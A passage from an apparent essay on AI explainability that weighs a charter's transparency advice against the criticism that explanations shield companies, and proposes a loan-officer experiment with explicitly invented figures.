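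Chraibi Kaadoud's position can answer part of this criticism. The charter's advice on human control begins with people's freedom not to use an AI system they judge unethical or unsafe. The charter also calls for ways to challenge decisions, and it does not present explanations as enough to create trust. A charter written only to reassure people would have little reason to include these points.

The criticism fits other parts of the charter rather well. The charter states that understanding a system helps encourage its adoption, and Dihnamic's partners offer services for each recommendation. Under transparency, it recommends that organisations regularly check whether their explanations are acceptable and intelligible to the intended audience. The transparency recommendations do not include checking whether the explanations are true to the model, so a company could follow them and still give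 an explanation that is clear and acceptable to its audience but false.

An experiment could separate justified trust from mere acceptance. Suppose loan officers handle 100 applications with a system that gives the right advice on 80 and the wrong advice on 20. The officers must approve or refuse each loan, so rejecting wrong advice gives the right decision. These invented results show what researchers should look for:

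| Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total advice accepted | Right final decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70 | 14 | 84 | 76 |
| Persuasive | 74 | 19 | 93 | 75 |
| Useful | 74 | 8 | 82 | 86 |

The officers trust the system more with the persuasive explanation but make slightly worse decisions. They do much better with the useful explanation, while accepting less of the system's advice overall. The persuasive explanation would probably score higher on a questionnaire about trust, so studies need to include cases where the system is mistaken and measure people's decisions.

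The shield hypothesis also needs evidence from organisations. Researchers could record how often an explanation leads a company to correct, delay or abandon a system, and how often it helps someone like the loan applicant to overturn a decision. Explanations give people real power over AI if they often do this, but if companies nearly always go ahead with the system unchanged after adding an explanation, Berkouk and colleagues are probably right. Dihnamic works with the kinds of organisation that could provide this evidence.
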